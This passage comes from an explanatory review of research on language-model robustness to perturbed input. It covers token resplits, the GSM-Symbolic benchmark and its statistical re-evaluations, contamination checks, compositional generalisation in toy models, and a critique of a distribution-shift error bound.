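Resplit text is usually longer, and the extra length might cause errors. To test this, the researchers selected resplits with at most 5 percent more tokens than the original. Accuracy still fell from 78.9 to 71.1 percent in Hungarian and from 66.9 to 62.5 percent in Hindi. It barely changed in English, from 88.0 to 87.9 percent, and rose slightly in French. The researchers conclude that the changed boundaries matter apart from length. That seems right for Hungarian and Hindi. But resplits that add so few tokens may also leave most words intact, so the small changes in English and French don't show that length caused the larger losses from longer resplits.

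For some languages, the test is hardly possible with certain tokenisers. Qwen3's tokeniser breaks Gujarati into pieces close to single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 valid splits. With Gemma's tokeniser, which has larger Gujarati tokens, there are about 10<sup>60</sup>.

### New token sequences, familiar words

These results show that a model can handle forms that don't appear exactly in its training data, but not that it can handle forms unlike anything there. The token sequence for a resplit "pencils" is new, but web text contains "pencisl", "pen-cils" broken across two lines, and "p e n c i l s". The tokeniser breaks these strings into small pieces too, and the model has to infer the intended word from them.

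Correctly spelt text provides similar practice. Zheng and colleagues give the example of GPT-2's tokeniser, which keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". The two words share no tokens, so a model that learns how its tokens are spelt can predict text better than one that doesn't.

Studies of models' internal states support this explanation. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are normally a single token, split each at random into two to five pieces, and gave them to Llama2-7B. At each layer, they checked which token in the vocabulary was closest to the hidden state of the last piece. For 93.2 percent of the words, the closest token was the original word in at least one layer. When they added typos instead of splitting words at random, the model recovered the correctly spelt word in 66 percent of cases. Recovery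 followed a similar pattern across the layers in both experiments.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of twelve models from eight families, describes how models combine the pieces of a word that has been split into several tokens. In the early layers, attention first carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and another part of the network then combines it with the last piece. The study covers only words that are normally one token, so it does not establish whether models process rare words, which are always split, in the same way.

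Yang and colleagues tested whether models need the recovered words to answer questions. They split questions into characters and subtracted the component corresponding to each recovered word from the models' hidden states. Doing this from an early layer onwards reduced accuracy substantially, but starting in a late layer had little effect. Preventing the letters of a word from exchanging information in the early layers also reduced accuracy. The models therefore seem to convert the unfamiliar sequence into familiar words and then use those words to answer.

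However, the number of words a model recovers doesn't predict how well it answers. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 53.8 percent of the original tokens at any layer and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9 percent and lost 35.8 points. Yang and colleagues found that early recovery was associated with robustness within a family of models, but could not explain the differences between families.

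### A form with no seen relative

A harder test would use a form that resembles nothing in the training data. One way is to replace every token with another according to a random table, so that "pencils" might become "harbour" and "boxes" might become "seventeen". The coded question would not resemble misspelt or spaced-out text. But neither a model nor a person could work out the table from one short question, so the model's failure would not be evidence about its robustness.

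Including the table in the prompt would make the question solvable but also more familiar, because the web contains many codes with instructions for reading them. A researcher could also replace "pencils" with a token that is in the vocabulary but never occurred in training, and define it in the prompt, but definitions of new words are common in ordinary text. Researchers can make the task less familiar, but any explanation that makes it solvable will probably resemble something the model has seen.

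Kaplan and colleagues ran a partial version of such a test. They took words that Llama2-7B normally receives as several tokens and copied the last token's hidden state, a list of numbers, from a middle layer. They then inserted it into a new prompt as if it were the input for a single token, and asked the model to repeat the word. With states from the best layers, the model succeeded 64 percent of the time, although it had never received those numbers as input. But the model had computed them itself, and its layers pass information in a largely shared format, so the new input closely resembled other states inside the model.

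The rarity view is therefore consistent with these experiments if exposure to similar forms counts as well as exposure to identical ones. Making predictions from it then requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on knowing which forms the model got right. The number of tokens is not enough. Finer splits usually do more harm, but regrouping the digits of a ten-digit number nearly doubled Llama's accuracy while leaving the number of tokens at four. A person's sense of similarity doesn't predict accuracy reliably either, as GPT-4's uneven results on shift ciphers showed.

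## Did the edited question stay inside the training distribution?

Changing the numbers in a word problem leaves the story and the steps the same, so a model that gets the new version wrong appears to have failed on in-distribution input. GSM-Symbolic, the best-known test of this kind, is a good case for checking whether the edited questions are in-distribution, because its questions are public and other researchers have compared them with the originals.

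### Fifty versions of a hundred questions

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates. For each template, an annotator marked the names and numbers that could change, listed the values each could take, and added conditions, most often that a division must give a whole number. A program then filled in the templates at random. The team generated 50 versions of each question and treated the 5,000 new questions as 50 tests of 100 questions each. They read ten random versions of every template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

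They tested 25 models. Each prompt began with eight worked examples and told the model to think step by step. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy on the 100 originals | Average accuracy on the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% |
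| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants. Across the 50 tests, the gap between the worst and best scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names left accuracy close to the original score, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Adding two conditions to each question lowered accuracy to 44.8 percent for Phi-3.5-mini and 88.0 percent for GPT-4o, though such questions are harder for anyone.

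Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models can't reason logically and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. They also suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into that data. The two explanations imply different normal scores. If the models imitate familiar solutions, the variants expose a weakness that the originals hide, but if the models had already seen the originals, their score on the variants is their real level.

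A drop in average score is weak evidence for brittleness, because even a brittle model's average would stay the same if the new numbers came from the same distribution as the old ones. A real drop means the variants are harder or the models had some advantage on the originals.

### How much of the drop is chance?

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) points out that scores on a test of only 100 questions vary a good deal even if a model's ability doesn't. If a model has an 80 percent chance of getting each question right, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests will typically be about 18 points apart. The gaps of 12 and 15 points that Mirzadeh's team found striking are smaller than that, probably because some templates are nearly always easy for a model and others nearly always hard,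 so its total varies less than it would if every question were equally hard.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied, in a later version of their paper, that coin tosses are the wrong comparison because someone who understands a question should get every renamed version right, so the variation should be close to zero. They accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. The critics are right that the total varies no more than chance would predict, but a model whose answer to one simple problem depends on chance is still brittle.

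Ivanova and colleagues also tested each model's change in score separately, using the published totals. Three models did significantly worse on the variants, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Two of these four results probably come from mistakes in the published table, which gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b the same score on the variants, 25.6 percent, and both versions of Llama3-8b 74.6 percent. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the base versions and reports 47.7 percent for Gemma-7b and 47.4 percent for Llama3-8b.

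Their study is the most complete re-evaluation so far. It covers 20 of the 25 models, all with public weights, and leaves out the four from OpenAI. Because they had each model's answer to every question, not just the totals, they could use a mixed model, which is a better statistical method.

The method deals with the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. A language model that can't handle percentages will fail nearly all versions of a percentage question, and counting each failure separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The mixed model therefore gives every template its own level of difficulty and asks whether being a variant makes a question harder on top of that:

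$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + u_t + b\,v$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $a$ is a general level, $u_t$ is the easiness of template $t$, and $v$ is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The coefficient $b$ measures the effect of changing an original into a variant, and is usually written as an odds ratio, $e^b$. For phi-2 the odds ratio was 0.23, so if the model had a 50 percent chance of solving an original question, it would have about a 19 percent chance of solving the variant. To see how far chance might have moved each estimate, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the set of 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the regression to that sample. They repeated this 2,000 times.

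When tested individually, eight of the 20 language models did significantly worse on the variants, and none did significantly better. But 20 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold should produce about one false positive. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. After correction, only phi-2's drop remained significant.

The other drops may still be real. The correction is designed to prevent even one false claim, so it will discard real effects when there are only 100 originals to compare with. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, all the models would score higher on them.

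### Larger numbers in the variants

The originals did have easier numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the new numbers close to the old ones, but acknowledged that they had to widen the ranges slightly to get enough valid versions of each question. If a quarter of the guests leave a party, for example, the number of guests has to be a multiple of four. There are only ten such numbers up to 40, so a template that varied nothing else would have to go up to 200 to produce 50 versions. Widening a range mostly adds larger numbers, because a count of guests can't go below one.

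Ivanova and colleagues found that the template the original paper uses as its illustration can't produce the question it was made from. In that question, a boy has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 14 balls. The template draws a total between 100 and 500 and a number of balls between 85 and 200.

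To measure this across the whole dataset, Długosz and colleagues defined what we can call the number load of a question. They take every whole number written in digits, find its logarithm to base 10, and add the results:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

A question containing 5, 12 and 30 has a load of 0.70 + 1.08 + 1.48 = 3.26. Changing 30 to 300 raises it to 4.26, because making any one number ten times larger adds exactly 1. Maya's pencil problem, with 3, 12 and 7, has a load of 2.40. Changing the number of pencils in each box from 12 to 14 raises the load only to 2.47, but changing it to 48,317 would raise it to 6.01. The load of the question about the toys rises from 5.14 in the original to 7.38 in a variant with 71, 47, 30 and 238.

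The researchers chose logarithms because longer numbers tend to break into more tokens and because larger numbers are probably rarer in training text. Larger numbers in the question also tend to give rarer answers, which GPT-4 found harder to produce in the counting experiments. Mistral-7B-Instruct made two kinds of error on the toy variant. It first made an arithmetic error, adding 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from 158, instead of the other way around, and concluded that the question contained an error.

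Comparing all the numbers in the two sets gave a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. At the cutoff where that gap occurs, the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points smaller among the variants than among the originals. The p-value, below 0.001, deserves less weight because the test assumes independent numbers and these came from only 100 templates. The shift itself doesn't depend on that assumption, since it is measured directly from the two published sets of questions.

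Długosz and colleagues then added number load to the mixed model, which in effect tests whether variants are still harder than originals with equally large numbers. The table shows the eight models that had a significant drop before any correction. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between originals and variants.

| Model | Originals | Variants | p-value | p-value after Holm correction | Odds ratio, before and after controlling for number load | p-value after controlling for number load |
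|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.23, 0.31 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.33, 0.59 | 0.239 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 | 0.43, 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.432 | 0.50, 0.66 | 0.207 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.432 | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.013 |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.443 | 0.42, 0.49 | 0.081 |
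| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.588 | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.046 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.588 | 0.50, 0.58 | 0.133 |

Four of the eight drops lose significance, but larger numbers may not explain all four. They seem to explain a good part of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini, whose odds ratio moves from 0.33 to 0.59. For gemma-2b, the odds ratio hardly moves, and the p-value merely crosses the threshold.

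Number load is also a crude measure. Długosz and colleagues note that it ignores decimals, fractions, carrying and the way each model's tokeniser splits numbers. A more direct check was to have the models write a short Python program and let the computer do the arithmetic. In the simpler version of this test, phi-2 scored 63 percent on the originals and 66.6 percent on the variants, so its 20-point drop disappeared. Of the eight models, only Phi-3.5-mini still had a significant drop, with a p-value just under 0.05. Asking for a program changes more than the arithmetic, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that phi-2 could usually set up the right calculation.

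Mirzadeh and colleagues thought arithmetic was unlikely to matter much. They extracted the calculations from Gemma2-9b-it's written answers and found that 98.9 percent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the variants. This small difference grows over several steps because errors accumulate. If a problem needs four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, the model would complete 95.7 percent of GSM8K problems and 93.4 percent of the variants without an arithmetic error. That difference would account for about 2 of the 7.9 points this model lost in the original study.

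The variants still fall within the training distribution. Three-digit numbers are common in word problems, and a question with 238 toys would be ordinary on a homework site. The mix of questions did change, which is a small covariate shift relative to GSM8K. The wrong answers are therefore still errors on in-distribution questions, but the average drop no longer shows that the models depend on familiar numbers, because part of it comes from harder arithmetic.

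The same edit may move a question further from the training data in other languages. MGSM-Pro applies the template method to nine languages. According to its abstract, changing the digits caused large drops in performance in many languages with little training data.

### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a second test, GSM-NoOp, with questions meant to differ from those in the training data. Each question included a clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9 to 63.1 percent and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7 to 18.0. The team attributed the drops to training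 on word problems that contain only necessary information, from which models learn to use every number they see.

If that is right, the failures are errors under distribution shift. But an added clause can also change what the question means. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged only 117 to be irrelevant. One rejected clause says "last month they were on sale for €12 each", which might leave a reader unsure which price to use. With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. With the 117 approved clauses, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

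This is good evidence that ambiguity contributed to the effect, but a language model chose the harmless clauses, and it may have picked ones that are easy for language models to ignore. A second model approved 36 percent of the clauses instead of 12, and the two agreed only weakly on which ones. Still, the drop was near zero with either selection. Human judges would be more convincing. But the kiwi question doesn't seem ambiguous, since small kiwis still count toward the total.

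### When the original is the unusual question

When a benchmark is contaminated, the original questions are the unusual input, because they are among the very few questions of their form that the model has already seen. The edited variants measure its ordinary performance. Suppose a model can solve 80 percent of problems like those in GSM8K and has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 originals. It will get those 30 right, plus 80 percent of the other 70, for a score of 86, but it will score 80 on the variants. This 6-point drop is about the size of those in the table, and it comes entirely from the memorised answers.

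The most direct check is to write a new test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new questions meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that does much better on the old questions than on the new ones has probably overfitted to the old ones, learning those particular questions better than the skill they are supposed to test. GSM1k was kept private so that it couldn't leak into training data. But this means outsiders can't check whether its questions are slightly harder, as they could with GSM-Symbolic, and a gap in scores points to contamination only if the two tests are equally difficult.

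The re-evaluation gives some evidence about which drops might come from memorised questions. If a model has memorised an original but can't solve the problem, it will get the original right and nearly all the variants wrong. Długosz and colleagues counted the templates on which a model's accuracy differed by more than 80 points between the original and its variants. The published count doesn't include the direction of each difference, so it only gives an upper limit on the effect of memorisation. If the original was easier in every case, the eight such templates for gemma-2-9b could account for nearly all of its 7.9-point drop, and the nine for phi-2 could account for at most 9 of its 20 points.

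Długosz's team believe that gemma-2-9b's drop on the variants comes from patterns it learned in training, because the drop appeared only with the original prompt and didn't depend on the size of the numbers. Memorised answers explain the scores less well. When the team gave the model worked examples in a more structured format, it scored 72 percent on the originals and 71.2 percent on the variants, up from 69 and 61.1. The gap closed because the score on the variants rose, whereas a prompt that disrupted memorisation should have lowered the score on the originals.

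Newer models show smaller gaps. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants and their originals. The model got 97.9 percent of the originals right and 96.6 percent of the variants. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the variant in 5. The 1,000 pairs come from 100 templates, so one awkward template can produce several of the 18.

Kutakh treats the variants as questions that cannot have been in any training data. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, but Apple has since published the templates and the 5,000 questions, and a newer model may have trained on them. If a model's training data included both the original questions and the variants, contamination would leave no gap between its scores on the two.

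### Searching the training data

When the training data are public, a researcher can search them for the question. This is a good test for contamination, since finding the exact text with its answer confirms it. It is a poor test of whether a question is in-distribution, because almost any newly written question will return no matches, however ordinary it is. Searching for a shorter phrase, such as "How many pencils does she have left?", will return more matches, but a common phrase can occur in an uncommon problem.

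Exact search also misses reworded copies. A translation of a test question, or a version with new names, gives a model the same solution but shares few long strings with the original. Developers' filters for removing test questions have the same weakness if they rely on matching text. This weakness matters more now that developers generate large amounts of synthetic mathematics in the style of GSM8K, because a program that rewrites existing questions may produce one very close to a GSM-Symbolic variant.

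A search also cannot find a question that appeared only in an unpublished part of the model's training, such as post-training. A few thousand math word problems at that stage could have a large effect.

### Asking the model how likely the question is

Researchers can also use the model's probabilities to estimate how familiar a question is. If the model has memorised an original question, it should predict its words and numbers unusually well.

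With templates, we can run a version of this test in which we rank each original question and its 50 variants by the probability the model gives them. If the model has no special knowledge of the original, and all 51 versions come from the same process, the original has a 1 in 51 chance of ranking first. Over 100 templates, we would expect about two originals to rank first by chance, so 30 would be strong evidence of memorisation.

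GSM-Symbolic doesn't meet the second condition. Its variants contain larger numbers, which are harder to predict even for a model that has memorised nothing. If a model assigns equal probability to 100 possible values, the number adds 4.6 to the loss, and with 400 possible values it adds 6.0. Many originals would rank high for that reason alone, so the larger numbers would complicate this test as well as the accuracy results.

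The probability a model assigns to a question doesn't reveal every kind of memorisation. Post-training usually trains a model to produce the answer but not to predict the question, so a model could learn the answer to a test question at that stage without getting much better at predicting the question. Checking the answer's probability too would help, but a model that can solve the problem will also assign the right answer a high probability. And if the model learned from a paraphrase, it may assign the original wording no higher a probability than any other wording.

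A more basic problem with using the model's probability to measure distribution membership is that it only estimates how common a text is. The estimate will be least reliable for rare text, where the model had little to learn from. If a model gives a question a low probability and then answers it wrongly, the question may be rare, or the model may be poor at both predicting and solving questions of that type. A second model can provide an independent estimate, as GPT-2 did in the cipher experiments, but it learned from different data. Post-training makes the estimate worse, because an assistant's probabilities no longer reflect how often people write things on the web.

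### Generating the data from a known process

Researchers can avoid these problems by writing the data-generating process themselves, as Madan and colleagues did for images. For example, they could write a program that generates pencil problems with every number drawn evenly from 1 to 99, and train a small model only on its output. A problem with 14 pencils would then be as probable as one with 12, and a problem with 238 would have probability zero. The researchers could also remove every problem containing 14 from the training sample. Those problems would still be in-distribution, because the program produces them regularly, but the model would not have been trained on them. This separates density from exposure more cleanly than any search of web text can.

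This approach misses any wording the program doesn't produce. If the program always uses "gives away", then "Maya parts with seven" is outside the distribution, although on the web it is only a less common way of saying the same thing. A program that produced every natural paraphrase with its natural frequency would already be a very good language model. Starting from a pretrained model would supply the missing language, but part of the training data would then be unknown again.

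For number edits, one compromise doesn't require knowing the training distribution. Researchers could write new templates, use the same program to draw the numbers for both the "originals" and the variants, and publish only the originals. At first, every model should score the same on the two sets, apart from chance. If later models did better on the published set, the likely cause would be contamination, since neither set has larger numbers. Brittleness would not show in the averages, so the researchers would have to look for it within each template by counting how often a model solves some versions and fails on others.

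## Does adding a perturbed form to the training data make a model robust to it?

Forms that are rare in the training data are often also harder, and studies of already trained models can't separate the two effects. Testing whether exposure causes robustness therefore requires controlling the training data. If two training sets differ only in whether they contain a certain form, and only the model trained on that form can handle it, then exposure made the difference.

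### Two operations on strings of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models from scratch in an artificial setting they call DataAlchemy. Each question is a short string of letters followed by instructions. The instruction F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. Given APPLE and the instructions F1 and F2, the model should write

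$$\text{APPLE} \;\xrightarrow{\text{F1}}\; \text{NCCYR} \;\xrightarrow{\text{F2}}\; \text{CCYRN}$$

The training examples include the middle string, so the model learns to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A response is an exact match only if both the steps and the answer are right.

| Test | Example | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence seen in training | Train on F1 F1, test on F1 F1 | 100% |
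| New combination of familiar operations | Train on F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1, test on F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| One familiar and one new operation | Train on F1 F1, test on F1 F2 | 0% |
| Only a new operation | Train on F1 F1, test on F2 F2 | 0% |

The two zeros show little about robustness, because "F2" is an arbitrary label and a model can't infer its meaning without having seen it used. The second row is more informative, because the model had been trained on both operations.

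In that test the model always got the first step right and then almost always applied the wrong operation. Every training sequence that began with F2 continued with F1, so a model could ignore the second instruction after F2 and still make no errors in training. Even the 0.01 percent is probably coincidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that for a string like ANAN, both operations give NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006 percent, have this property.

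A model trained only on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 always gave the right answer, but its steps were always wrong. It applied the operations in the order it had learned, and the order of these two doesn't affect the result. When F1 was replaced with an operation that reverses the string, the order did matter, and the answers were wrong too.

Zhao and colleagues quickly repaired the failure by fine-tuning the model on data that included examples of the missing sequence of instructions. A share of about 0.00015 was enough, or about 70 examples if that is a share of all four-letter strings. Madan's team did not have the same success when they retrained classifiers on discovered errors. This is probably because a missing sequence is a single rule that a few examples can teach, while their errors were scattered through a space with many dimensions.

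Fine-tuning helped less when the strings themselves were new. When familiar letters appeared in new arrangements, accuracy recovered quickly if the added examples were close to the test strings, but it stayed near its lowest level once the examples differed from the test strings by three edits.

### Other lengths and added noise

A model trained on strings of four letters scored 100 percent on new questions of that length and 0 percent on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, it answered with only four letters. Padding every training example to the same total length didn't help, but joining examples together and cutting them into blocks did, apparently because the model then trained on pieces of text of different lengths.

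After fine-tuning on two-step problems, the pretrained models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B both scored 100 percent on two-step problems and 0 percent on one-step problems. On three-step problems, LLaMA3-8B scored 0 percent and Qwen3-14B scored 0.26 percent.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of format by inserting meaningless tokens into the questions, deleting tokens, or replacing them. With 5 percent noise, exact match fell from 100 to 32.3 percent for LLaMA3 and to 10.0 percent for Qwen3. With 30 percent noise, it was about 1 percent or less for both. But some of these edits don't preserve meaning. If a noise token replaces a letter of APPLE, no reader can tell which letter was there, since the strings are arbitrary. Part of the drop is therefore due to lost information, not brittleness. Lost information can't explain all of the drop, because inserted tokens, which remove nothing, did the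 most damage in the models trained from scratch.

### What the error bound allows

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem relating test error to the distance between the training and test distributions. If $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ the test distribution, $\hat{R}_P$ the average loss on $n$ training examples and $B$ the largest possible loss, the theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

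$$R_Q \le \hat{R}_P + 2B\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of questions. If 2 percent of the questions in $P$ and 12 percent of those in $Q$ contain a typo, and the two distributions are otherwise identical, the distance is 0.1. If the largest possible loss is 1, the middle term then allows the error rate to rise by up to 0.2.

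This is twice as large as necessary. Even a model that fails on every question with a typo and no others would have its error rate rise from 2 to 12 percent, or by 0.1. The factor of 2 is needed only for losses that can be negative, and error rates can't be negative.

The bound also applies to average error, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular kind of question. If 2 percent of questions contain typos in both training and use, the distance is zero, but a model with an error rate of 2 percent could still fail on every one of those questions. Most edit tests apply the edit to every question. In this example, a test set containing only questions with typos would be at a distance of 0.98 from the training distribution. The bound would then allow the error rate to rise by up to 1.96, which is no constraint because an error rate can't exceed 1.

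A model can fail when the distance is large, but the distance doesn't predict whether it will. Many models answer most questions correctly on a test made up only of non-canonical token sequences, even though that test is at the greatest possible distance, 1.

A more serious problem is that the proof treats the model as if it were chosen before the training examples were drawn. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent losses can differ from its expected value. But training selects a model because it does well on those examples, so its losses on them are no longer a fair sample.

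A model that only memorises shows what goes wrong. Suppose it stores 10,000 training questions with their answers and gets every other question wrong. Its training loss is zero. If the test questions come from the same distribution, the distance is zero too, and for $\delta = 0.05$ the theorem limits the error rate to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.012$$

But with billions of possible questions, the true error rate is close to 100 percent, so the theorem as stated is false for models fitted to the same sample.

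One repair is to use the loss on held-out examples in place of the training loss. Another is to add a term for model complexity. If training could have produced any of $N$ models, the last term becomes

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a model with 600,000 parameters stored in 16 bits each, $\ln N$ is about 6.7 million. With half a million training examples and $B = 1$, this term is about 2.6, so the corrected bound is true but useless. The experimental results don't depend on the theorem.

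### Objections to the toy models

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects to drawing conclusions about reasoning models from a network with about 600,000 parameters. He argues that shifting letters is computation, not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a wrong one. He also notes that Zhao and colleagues don't compare their models with people, who also reason badly outside their own fields.

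The current version of the paper partly answers the objection about size by including models trained from scratch with up to 3 billion parameters, which behaved much like the small ones. After fine-tuning, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5 percent of new combinations right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01 percent. But the fine-tuning used about 3 million examples in one narrow format (24,000 steps of 128 examples). That much repetition could teach a model to ignore an instruction it would otherwise have followed, so the result doesn't show how these models would handle new combinations in ordinary use.

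Goedecke's point about reasoning matters less here because a mechanical task can test whether exposure to a form makes a model robust to it. The narrow training data is a bigger limitation. Two operations allow only four two-step sequences, and a model that has seen three of them has little evidence that the instructions are independent parts.

### New combinations after more varied training

Other experiments show that models can handle some combinations they have never seen if the training data are varied in the right way. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) uses COGS, a dataset that pairs simple English sentences with their meaning in logical notation. In its training set, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the test set, they occur as subjects, as in "The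 pizza in the oven burned". A small transformer trained on the original data got none of these test sentences right.

The researchers then repeated and extended an earlier team's experiment by adding another kind of phrase, such as "a man painting the spaceship", to the training data. When the new phrases occurred as both subjects and objects, accuracy on the unchanged test form rose to an average of 32.0 percent, though it varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. When they occurred only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2 percent. Moisio and colleagues conclude that the model has to see different kinds of noun phrase in the same positions before it treats them as interchangeable.

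Adding more sentences with the same structures but different words didn't help. In a slightly different version of the notation, the model scored 2.1 percent before 60 percent more of these sentences were added and 1.7 percent after. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for image generators, which produced new combinations of visual features more reliably when trained on more combinations than when trained on more images of each combination.

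Moisio and colleagues describe an argument by Geiger and others that such tests are unfair unless the training data show every type of phrase in every role. Moisio and colleagues reply that this requirement would rule out testing for something people do easily, since a reader can understand a long, newly invented noun phrase as the subject of a sentence. The fairness objection is stronger against the letter-string test, where the training data fit both the right rule and the wrong one.

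Models can sometimes also solve problems that take more steps than those in their training data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes transformers that learned to follow a chain of 12 links to its end. They trained on examples that needed at most four steps but solved every test example, including those that needed up to 11. This is easier than handling a longer string with a different layout, because each extra step repeats the same operation.

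Written reasoning steps in the training data can also help. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports that transformers generalised to new combinations when their training included chains of thought. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), such steps nearly always improved generalisation, though small models that were almost perfect on familiar problems still did much worse on unfamiliar structures. Zhao's models were also trained on chains of thought, so written steps are evidently not enough when the data contain so few combinations.

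The evidence for reinforcement learning is mixed. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model was trained with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. It improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems, and not at all if it had seen the parts only separately. However, the paper cites an earlier study by Yuan and others, which found that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69 percent on these skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two of them together.

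As with resplit text, training on related forms can substitute for training on the exact form, but the model usually needs examples showing that the parts of the form can be recombined. One or two such examples can help more than many copies of what the model has already learned.

### Training on edited text

The most direct way to make a model robust to an edit is to apply the edit to some of its training data, which researchers call noise augmentation when the edit is random noise such as typos. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, measured how far the benefit spreads to other edits. They used RoBERTa, a text classifier from 2019, which had to decide whether a table of facts supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. After ordinary training, they fine-tuned it on 500 statements with one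 type of edit and tested it on all five types:

| Fine-tuned on | Typos | Negation | Numbers | Places | Paraphrases | Unedited statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 57.3% | 46.9% | 67.2% | 70.2% | 67.1% | 72.7% |
| Typos | 59.2% | 43.7% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| Negation | 52.8% | 71.9% | 69.6% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 66.9% |
| Numbers | 47.3% | 49.6% | 85.4% | 83.0% | 57.6% | 62.1% |
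| Places | 47.4% | 53.9% | 84.6% | 86.1% | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| Paraphrases | 58.3% | 40.8% | 70.3% | 67.8% | 66.8% | 73.6% |

Training on perturbed statements helped a great deal with negation, numbers and places, but hardly at all with typos, and it did not help with paraphrases. The edits it helped with are the ones that often change the correct answer. Training on numbers also helped with places and vice versa, while accuracy on unedited statements fell by 11 to 17 points.

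A shortcut could explain this pattern. Changing a number or a place in a true statement usually makes it false, so the model may have learned to answer "contradiction" more often. That would raise its score on both kinds of edit and lower it on unedited statements. If so, some of the large gains in the table come from this shortcut rather than from robustness.

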